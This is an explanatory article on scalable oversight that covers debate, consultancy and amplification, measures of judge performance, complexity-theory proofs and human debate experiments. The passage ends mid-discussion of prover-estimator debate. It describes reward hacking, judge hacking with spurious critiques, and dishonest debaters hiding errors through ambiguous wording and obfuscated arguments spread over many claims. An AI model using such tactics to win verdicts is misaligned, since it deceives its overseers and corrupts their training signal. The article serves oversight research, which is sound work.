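# How well critics work in AI debate and amplification

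## How critics are used to oversee AI, and how their effect is measured

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding outputs that a person or another AI model rates highly, and users often decide whether to accept answers they could not have produced themselves. Both practices depend on recognising bad work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave the example of an AI system that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

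Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so when the supervisor approves a bad output by mistake, the system learns to produce more outputs like it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem gets worse when the supervisor is weaker than the system being trained, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

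One response is to add a critic. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains the need for one by ranking tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are harder tasks, such as a robot's backflip, that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. It is harder still to supervise a task when the answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and here an AI could point the flaw out. But the criticism may also be wrong, in which case someone has to point out the flaw in it, and so on.

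In this arrangement, a proposer gives an answer, a critic looks for flaws in it and states them, and a judge, who is weaker than the other two but trusted, gives the verdict. The proposer and the critic are often the same model under different instructions because, as Irving and colleagues pointed out, a proposer much stronger than its critic could lie in ways the critic cannot refute.

### Debate, consultancy and amplification

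In debate, two AI debaters argue before a judge and each tries to win. Irving and colleagues gave the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and the judge does not know whether a better choice exists. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when a debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge only has to settle the point on which the debaters disagree, not survey every destination. When OpenAI announced the idea, it compared the judge to a jury listening to rival expert witnesses. The method favours the truth only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated that as an empirical question, though they offered a theorem about idealised judges and a small experiment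 with images in support.

Many recent experiments use a simpler form of debate, in which the proposer writes a solution and the critic comments on it. The critic's instructions vary. The research group Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede that a solution was right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic could agree or disagree. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions in one prompt and to make the strongest case against them in another.

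In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer without an opponent, and in many versions the judge may question it. Alice now argues for Alaska, and Bali comes up only if the judge thinks of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user who reviews a single model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. Researchers use consultancy as the baseline for debate to measure what an opponent adds.

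How fair that baseline is depends on who picks the consultant's answer. Early experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) objected in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating such a consultant shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Open consultancy, in which the AI chooses the answer it defends, is a harder baseline to beat, but its results depend on present models' tendency to choose the right answer, which future models may not share.

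Amplification gives the overseer AI help, often by splitting a task into parts. A person who cannot name the best vacation may still be able to say which of two places is better. The AI answers the small questions, the person combines the answers, and the combined answers can then serve as training data. Finding the best of 64 destinations by pairwise comparison takes six rounds of a knockout tournament. A debate could settle the same question in two statements, because one debater, Alice, names a place and the other, Bob, only has to name a better one. Critics are one kind of help that amplification can use. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) groups amplification with methods in which a person judges a model's work with help from a critique-writing model, and then supervises the critique-writer in the same way.

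### What has to go right for a critic to help

The critic has to see the relevant material. If an AI reports that its program passed every test, the critic needs the test logs to check the claim. With only the report, it can at best find the claim implausible. The judge also needs some access to the facts. Irving and colleagues observed that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

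The critic also needs the time and ability to find a real flaw, which is harder than suspecting one. Arcadia Alignment published critiques of a program that was supposed to compute the average length of a random walk covering every point of a star-shaped network. The program used a formula that fitted the one sample in the problem statement. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, concluded that the formula matched them, and still insisted it was wrong. The judge put the proposer's chance of being right at 59%. In a better critique, the critic used a star with two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and said the correct value was 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct value is 5, so the program does fail on that input, but the critic had miscalculated the answer. On a different problem, even the strongest critique contained no failing input. It named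 a plausible weakness in the program's search method, but by the critic's own arithmetic, the program gave the right output on both inputs the critic worked through.

Even when a critic finds a flaw, the format can make it hard to convey to the judge. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words because in early runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. The limit stopped that, but it also kept the critic from explaining some objections clearly. To save money, Arcadia Alignment gave its critics no private space to reason, so they reasoned in front of the judge. They raised and withdrew false alarms before reaching a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

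Last, the judge has to uphold valid objections and reject invalid ones. An objection that sounds serious but names no real flaw is a spurious critique, and a critic that wins with these is judge hacking, or exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges that check the critic's claims from judges that only summarise them. The two can be hard to tell apart from their verdicts alone, because a judge that copies a good critic looks like a good judge. In a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) reported that one judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the questions, since critics tend to err on harder ones, but Elasky and colleagues suspected that the judge was largely accepting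 the critic's claims without checking them.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a proposer gives 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong, and the judge accepts any answer that the critic does not successfully challenge. Without a critic, 30% of the accepted answers are wrong.

In the same example, a critic now finds the flaw in 60% of the 30 wrong answers, or 18. The judge upholds 80% of these objections, so it rejects 14.4 wrong answers on average and accepts 15.6. The critic also objects to 20% of the 70 right answers, or 14. The judge upholds 25% of those objections, so it rejects 3.5 right answers and accepts 66.5. Of the 82.1 answers the judge accepts, 15.6 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers falls from 30% to about 19%.

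If the critic finds 90% of the flaws and nothing else changes, only 8.4 wrong answers get through and the error rate is about 11%. A better critic helps much less when the judge is poor. If the judge upholds half of all objections, valid or not, the critic that finds 60% of the flaws lowers the error rate only to 25%, and the judge also rejects 7 right answers.

Spurious critiques also increase errors. If the critic attacks all 70 right answers instead of 14, the original judge rejects 17.5 of them, and the error rate among accepted answers rises from 19% to about 23%, even though the critic finds exactly as many real flaws as before. This arithmetic also assumes that the critic's success and the judge's are independent. In real exchanges they probably aren't, because a subtle flaw is likely to be both hard to find and hard to explain.

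### Measuring the effect

To score a critic, an experimenter must know the right answers while the judge does not. The standard design is sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues developed from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The experimenters choose a task, such as giving medical advice, on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts evaluate the result at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to non-programmers who direct an AI that writes software.

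Many debate experiments replace the experts with an answer key and artificially create the gap between debaters and judge. In a hidden-source setting, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. In a visible-answer setting, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and lacks only the ability or time to check it. Results from one setting may not hold in the other, because a debater with a hidden source can help the judge just by quoting the right passage.

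The most common measure is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Judges may already know some answers, so in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate and measured the change.

Accuracy is a seriously flawed measure because it can give a high score to a judge that always agrees with the proposer. In the worked example, a judge that accepts all 100 answers is right 70% of the time without providing any oversight. With a proposer that is right 95% of the time, the same judge would score 95%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models mostly choose correct answers, OpenTrust would beat any method that relies on a weak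 judge's own judgment. They propose instead measuring how much better an AI scores when it argues for the truth than for a falsehood.

Other researchers still score the judge's verdicts but count two kinds of error separately. False acceptance is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and false rejection is the share of right answers that it rejects. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is a different measure, because it also depends on how many right answers there are. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse error for training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false rejection only withholds a reward.

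Two further measures combine both errors in one number. Call the right answers that the judge accepts *a*, the wrong answers it accepts *b*, the right answers it rejects *c*, and the wrong answers it rejects *d*. Macro-F1 is the plain average of two scores, 2*a*/(2*a*+*b*+*c*) for right answers and 2*d*/(2*d*+*b*+*c*) for wrong ones, so a judge that never rejects anything gets zero for half of its mark. The Matthews correlation coefficient is (*ad* − *bc*) divided by the square root of (*a*+*b*)(*a*+*c*)(*b*+*d*)(*c*+*d*). It is 1 for a perfect judge, around 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. Applied to the worked example, the measures come out like this:

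| Measure | Judge accepts everything | Critic finds 60% of flaws | Critic finds 90% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 70% | 81% | 88% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 30% | 19% | 11% |
| False acceptance | 100% | 52% | 28% |
| False rejection | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 (by convention) | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are evenly split, even when they are guessing, as a commenter on the post by Elasky and colleagues pointed out. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, and one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges agree more often, the measure could make debate look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and, in the case they recalculated, found that guessing accounted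 for about one percentage point of a 14-point advantage. They also checked their results with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus one, and is zero for any judge that guesses. The Matthews correlation also averages about zero for guessers, however often they say yes. Kenton and colleagues track this correlation during training and count a fall in it as reward hacking.

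All of these measures describe the judge, but training is meant to raise proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's own answers that are right. Either accuracy can change without the other. Arcadia Alignment notes that proposer accuracy can rise while judge accuracy stays the same, because training only needs verdicts that are informative on average. The speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* worried about the reverse, observing that experiments had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, when the goal was to make the models more accurate.

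Performance gap recovered expresses such a gain as a fraction of the possible gain. Burns and colleagues defined it for a strong model that learns from a weak one's labels. They divide the strong model's improvement over its weak supervisor by the improvement it would have made with correct labels, so 0 means it did no better than the supervisor and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Kenton and colleagues instead measure improvement over the best accuracy that training reached without a critic. On their mathematics problems, that was 72.6%, compared with 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% when the model trained on the answer key. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap, or 2.1 percentage points.

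## What proofs show about checking with a critic

The earliest evidence that a critic can help comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. The proofs replace the human judge with a simple program, or with a source of single human judgements, and show which problems a debate settles correctly if the honest debater plays well.

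### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Without hearing any statements, the judge can settle only the problems it can solve alone. After one statement from Alice, the proposer, it can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. If Bob, the critic, can reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement that no reply defeats. Each further exchange adds another layer of statement and reply to the questions the judge can settle.

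If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who wins from a given Go position when the rules limit the number of turns. A computer can limit its memory use by exploring one line of play at a time, but the number of lines is exponential. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing a single game, and the judge only has to check the moves and count the score. The proof is short because an older theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can take the form of such a game.

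Irving and colleagues also described a debate about how many prime numbers there are below 2ⁿ. The judge can quickly test whether a single number is prime. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names that half. They repeat this with that half until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For *n* = 100 this takes about 100 rounds, while testing every number would take about 10³⁰ tests.

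This requires both debaters to know the true counts. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results only as analogies and did not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They concluded from the theorem that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit how capable a well-supervised system can be.

### A first test with images

The same paper reported a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In this hidden-source setting, two debaters saw the digit and the judge did not. One debater argued for the correct label and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single non-black pixels, up to a total of four or six. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, with full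 access to the judge, so their play was close to optimal.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar commits to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first and last columns measure slightly different tasks. The judge chose among all ten digits when working alone, but only between the two claimed labels in a debate with commitment. Choosing between two labels is easier, but the liar could use whichever of the nine false labels worked best on each image. Debate still helped in the middle column, where the judge chose among all ten digits and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar.

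Commitment added 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six, because a liar who had named a digit could not adapt the lie to the pixels already revealed. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. The game differs greatly from an argument in words, where debaters can also lie about the evidence itself.

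### Cross-examination

In the 2018 theorem, the judge reads the whole exchange. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination in 2020. In its simplest form, the critic points to one disputed step and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little the judge then has to read. Its measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be certain of a correct verdict when the honest debater plays well.

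Their basic protocol concerns a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and output one by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Everyone knows how the gates are connected. For a given input, Alice claims that the circuit's final output is 0, and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob gives the number of one gate whose output, as Alice wrote it, does not follow from its inputs. If Alice wrote 1 for the final gate, he names that gate.
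3. The judge reads the gate's number, the output Alice gave for it and its two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule.
4. Bob wins if the gate is wrong or if it is the final gate and Alice wrote 1 for it. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice is right and has written everything down correctly, no gate is faulty, so any accusation fails. If the true output is 1 and Alice wrote 0, then some gate between the input and the output must be the first with a false value. Both of its inputs are correct, so its output breaks the gate's rule, and Bob can name it. Alice cannot avoid this by misreporting the input, because the judge reads those bits from the question itself.

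With 1,024 gates, a gate's number takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The judge reads those 10 bits and three one-bit values, for a total of 13 bits. With 1,048,576 gates, the number takes 20 bits and the judge reads 23. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates. Making the computation a thousand times larger adds only about 10 bits to the judge's reading. It adds far more work for the debaters, because Alice still has to write out a million values and Bob has to look through them.

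Brown-Cohen and colleagues then applied the same method to the judge's work. In the 2018 debate, the judge runs a polynomial-time check on the transcript. Alice can also write out that check gate by gate, and Bob can again point to one gate. They used this to prove that debate with a number of queries proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input in bits, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the judge may use a different set of fixed instructions, of polynomial length, for each input length. Debate can therefore still decide all the problems it could before, even when the judge reads only a tiny part of the transcript.

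If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. A judge who reads *q* bits, choosing each based on the ones before, has fewer than 2*^q* places it could ever look. If some input bit is not among them, the debaters can produce the same transcript for two inputs that differ only in that bit, and the judge will get one of them wrong. A judge who chooses at random where to look, and may be wrong a third of the time, must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

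Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but 20 is the lower limit. The number their method guarantees depends on the size of the judge's check. If that check takes *n*³ gates, where *n* is the length of the input, the judge reads about 63 bits. That is still very little, though a bit in a circuit is much easier to check than a sentence in an argument.

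### Debaters with limited computing power

These theorems allow the honest debater unlimited computing power, but a real AI system might lose a debate it should win because the honest strategy takes too long. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that limit the number of steps the honest strategy takes. If a procedure solves a problem in *T* steps, the honest debater needs roughly *T* log *T* steps to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

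The honest side needs so little because it never has to search for a winning argument. Alice carries out the procedure once and writes down every step. If she lies, Bob carries it out himself, compares his steps with hers and points to one that is wrong. In the debate about primes, by contrast, the known ways of finding the true counts take exponential time.

The new theorems achieve this efficiency only for problems whose solution someone could write out in a polynomial number of steps, each of which a person could check. That leaves out much of what the 2018 theorem covers. If Alice must first come up with a plan, the theorem takes the plan as given and limits only the work of showing that it is correct.

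Some steps call for human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The proofs treat human judgement as an oracle, something the procedure can consult but nobody can look inside. The AI debaters consult it by predicting what people would say, and the judge consults it by asking real people. Debate needs a second debater because the main theorems that let a weak verifier check a single untrusted prover no longer hold in general when the computation consults an oracle. Debate gets around this by assuming that one of the two debaters is honest. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call this a strong assumption and note that a single prover can be enough if the result would still hold if a small fraction of the oracle's answers were wrong.

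People often disagree, so the oracle has to be stochastic, meaning the same question can get different answers. In the later conference version, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) describe a human judgement as picking a person at random and asking them. Each question then has some probability of getting a "yes", and Alice has to state that probability.

One example is a debate between Alice and Bob over a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw and claims that three quarters of people would agree the flaw exists. If Bob accepts this figure, they randomly draw "yes" or "no", with a three-quarters chance of "yes", and move on. Each supplies a random number for the draw, so neither can rig it. If Bob disputes the figure, the debate stops and the judge asks people whether they agree. Alice wins if the share who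 agree is close enough to three quarters.

Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long procedure, so the theorem requires the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz. If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most *ε* on every question, the probability that the whole procedure ends in a "yes" must change by less than *K* times *ε*. An average over many people's answers meets this condition with a small *K*, because small errors barely change it. A procedure that checks whether the number of people who say "yes" is odd or even needs a large *K*, because a single changed answer flips the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that there is little point in computing a result this sensitive to small errors from human judgements.

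The number of human judgements needed for a disputed step does not depend on the length of the procedure, but it is huge. The judge draws 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. With a natural logarithm, that is about 20 million judgements on one question for *K* = 1 and about 80 million for *K* = 2. The protocol needs this many because the judge compares Alice's figure with the poll to within 1/(4*d*), which is a sixth of a percentage point when *K* = 1. Even an ordinary opinion poll with that margin of error would need a few hundred thousand people. Nobody could run the protocol as written with human raters, though better proofs might lower the number of judgements.

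The theorem also guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Raising this to 99% by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict requires about 130 debates. If Bob disputes nothing, there is no need to ask any people.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a version of the proof written for the proof checker Lean, with somewhat different constants. It confirms that the protocol is correct and counts how often each participant consults the oracle. It does not count any other computing time or cover memory use.

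### What the proofs assume about the critic and the judge

In the previous section's worked example, the critic could miss flaws and the judge could rule wrongly on objections. The proofs for circuits in effect assume that neither happens.

The critic must be able to find the faulty step. In a circuit, Bob can do this by repeating the whole computation. In doubly-efficient debate, he must also predict human answers very accurately on any question that comes up, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much of AI systems. If Bob can tell that a conclusion is false but cannot feasibly locate the error, Alice wins. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) address it with newer protocols.

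The proofs require the judge to be right about single steps, which is trivial when the step is a logic gate. A judge in these proofs would not have accepted the critic's miscalculation about the random-walk program described earlier, because the judge would have done the calculation itself. For steps that depend on human judgement, the proofs can handle disagreement between people but not shared mistakes, because they define the right answer as the one the procedure would reach using the answers people give. If most people miss a certain kind of flaw, an honest debater who follows the protocol will miss it too. In slides on the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this bias as a problem for future research, since debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong.

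The judge must also let one faulty step decide the whole debate. Irving and colleagues expected some people to find this unnatural. If a debater makes one moving argument and one weak one, and the opponent refutes the weak one, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the moving one. The rule also works badly for a case built from many pieces of weak evidence, where losing one piece changes little. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. Doubly-efficient debate uses probabilities for a similar purpose.

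Even when all these assumptions hold, transcripts that lead to the same correct verdict can differ in what else they convey to the judge, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

### Debaters who must learn what convinces the judge

The proofs so far show that a good strategy exists, but not that training will find it. They also assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the debaters face a series of questions and see only the judge's verdict after each one, never the correct answer. A mistake is a round in which the proposer answers wrongly, whatever the verdict, so counting mistakes measures the proposer's accuracy.

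Each debater's usual objective is to minimise its loss, the number of rounds it loses. This is a poor objective for the critic because some rounds are irrefutable, meaning that the proposer gives the right answer with an argument that no reply can defeat. In the worst case, every round is irrefutable and the critic loses them all whatever it does. Every critic therefore has the same worst-case loss, even one that always supports the proposer.

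Lechner and colleagues propose that the critic instead minimise its regret, which is its loss minus the number of irrefutable rounds. The proposer's regret equals its loss, since a proposer that knew how the judge decides could win every round. They prove that the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two regrets. Exactly one debater loses each round, so the two losses add up to the total number of rounds. The two regrets therefore add up to the number of rounds that are not irrefutable. Irrefutable rounds contain no mistakes, so the number of mistakes cannot exceed this sum.

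They show how much this can matter with a deliberately simple example. The same question, with two possible answers, comes up again and again. The proposer picks an answer and one of two arguments. If it picks the decisive argument, the judge announces the correct answer regardless of the critic's reply. Otherwise, the judge repeats the critic's answer. The debaters know neither the correct answer nor which argument is decisive. The proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument and keeps it until it loses a round.

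A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the critic always agrees with the proposer, the judge approves that wrong answer in every round and the proposer never has a reason to change, so the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is at least 250. A critic that always gives the opposite answer has zero regret. It makes the proposer lose with every combination except the right answer and the decisive argument, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5. With either critic, the proposer loses at most 1.5 rounds on average, so its record of wins would not show which critic it faced.

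The example shows that minimising worst-case loss, the usual standard for an optimal critic, does not guarantee that a critic will catch any errors. It does not show that critics trained to win will become agreeable. Minimising worst-case loss permits the agreeable critic but does not favour it, and the contrary critic also wins more rounds against this particular proposer.

In another constructed case, debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate to learn the correct answers make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperative debaters deserves more attention, although they assume in their model that the debaters try to find the truth.

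They also examined what happens when some of the judge's verdicts are wrong. When a learner gets the correct answer after each question and *k* of those answers are false, good methods make about *k* extra mistakes, plus a term that matters less as the rounds go on. Learning from debate can be much more sensitive to wrong verdicts. For any number *d*, there are problems where the best deterministic learner would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts force every learner to make on the order of *k* times *d*. This holds even for cooperative debaters that don't try to exploit the judge. Debaters trained to win may look for the judge's errors, and the later section on training covers what happens when they do.

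## Errors that a critic cannot locate

An honest critic can lose a debate even if the judge makes no mistakes, because it may know that an answer is wrong but be unable to find the error. Researchers ran into this problem when they held debates between people.

### The human experiments

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). Two debaters who understood the question well stood in for powerful AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One problem is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more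 than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

Many of the judges hired online were inattentive, so the team introduced a screening test. To qualify, people had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

The team kept changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters from exploiting them. In the first debates, both sides wrote free text, and the results were unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. The team then made each side break its argument into a few short claims. The debate continued on one disputed claim at a time until the disagreement was narrow enough to judge.

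Dishonest debaters responded by using ambiguous words. In a debate about a melting iceberg, one of them used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the trapped air in one claim, and only the ice in another. Each claim was true under its own meaning, but no single meaning made both true. In cross-examination, the team let debaters question a copy of their opponent that had not seen the later part of the debate and so could not adjust its definitions to fit it. Human debaters could not be copied, so they replayed the debate from an earlier point if an answer surprised them.

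None of these rules solved the problem of long or confusing arguments. In a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, that one pipe had higher pressure and squirted farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but she could not find the flaw. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but the rules were supposed to spare judges from comparing two whole arguments.

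In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could apparently construct such an argument, which they called an obfuscated argument, for every physics question they had been studying. Their evidence consists of examples, not win rates. According to a reply to a reader's question, the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The experiments therefore show that skilled people can find this strategy, but not how often it would work.

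### How to hide an error

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can make an error that a critic cannot locate. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that neither debater can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, but her opponent, Bob, cannot tell which one because he cannot settle A.

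Alice can then split each of these claims. To split a claim P, she picks another unsettled statement, Q, and makes two new claims:

1. Q implies P.
2. If Q implies P, then P is true.

If P is true, both new claims are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on Q. Ten rounds of splitting a false P therefore produce 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

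Bob knows that F is false, so he knows that one of the 1,024 claims must be false, but he doesn't know which. If he can choose one for the judge to check, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false one. Checking all of them at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours.

A judge who sides with Alice whenever Bob fails to name an error will almost always accept this false argument. The judge could instead side with Bob when he insists that there is an error somewhere, but then Bob could defeat any sound argument with 1,024 steps by making the same claim. Spot checks barely help. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and finds no error in ten randomly chosen steps, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to only 50.2%.

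Arguments about physics are less tidy, but dishonest debaters can build them in a similar way. They look for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right but has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that were less than half written out and already had around 30 claims each. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

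A critic who cannot locate an error can sometimes still explain why an argument is suspicious. One of Barnes and Christiano's examples concerns RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can prove that it has prime factors by using a test that does not reveal them. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Neither debater can say which claim is false without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that an error in the proof of the test would be much easier to find than a factor. But in physics, an expert may distrust an argument only because similar ones have gone wrong before, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

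Even the debate about primes in the previous section can fail like this. Suppose both debaters know the total but can only estimate the count for part of the range unless that part is very small. Alice overstates the total by eight and spreads the excess so that the count for each half looks only slightly too high. Bob has to guess which half to challenge each time. If the range is eventually split into 1,024 small parts and Alice has overcounted eight of them by one, Bob's guesses lead him to a wrong count in only one debate out of 128.

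Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for debaters to find a single error, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make it wrong. Doubly-efficient debate, described in the previous section, requires Alice to write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this is often infeasible because the version of a computation that a human could check may be far too long to write out, even if the AI's own version is short.

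Amplification has the same weakness. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes described a form of amplification that trains a model to imitate a large tree of people working on parts of a problem. If the tree contains questions that the model cannot answer, the result may be wrong, and the overseer may have to unpack the whole tree to find out.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the critic does not have to find the error. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. The debate goes like this:

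1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives "yes" or "no", and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
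4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the question that Alice split. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction she bet on, she gains on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. Once the subclaims are simple enough, the judge decides the last one and that verdict settles Alice's final bet.

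For example, suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and Alice bets that this is too high. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%, Alice gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a weight for that round, and Bob loses the same amount.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He can therefore consistently give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim no chance. Alice cannot profit by betting against any of the 90% figures, because she does not know which subclaim is false.

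Bob could also use this tactic against a sound argument. He could give each of ten true subclaims a 90% chance of being true and still insist that the conclusion is false. Alice would know that each figure was slightly too low, but she would earn little by exposing any one of them.

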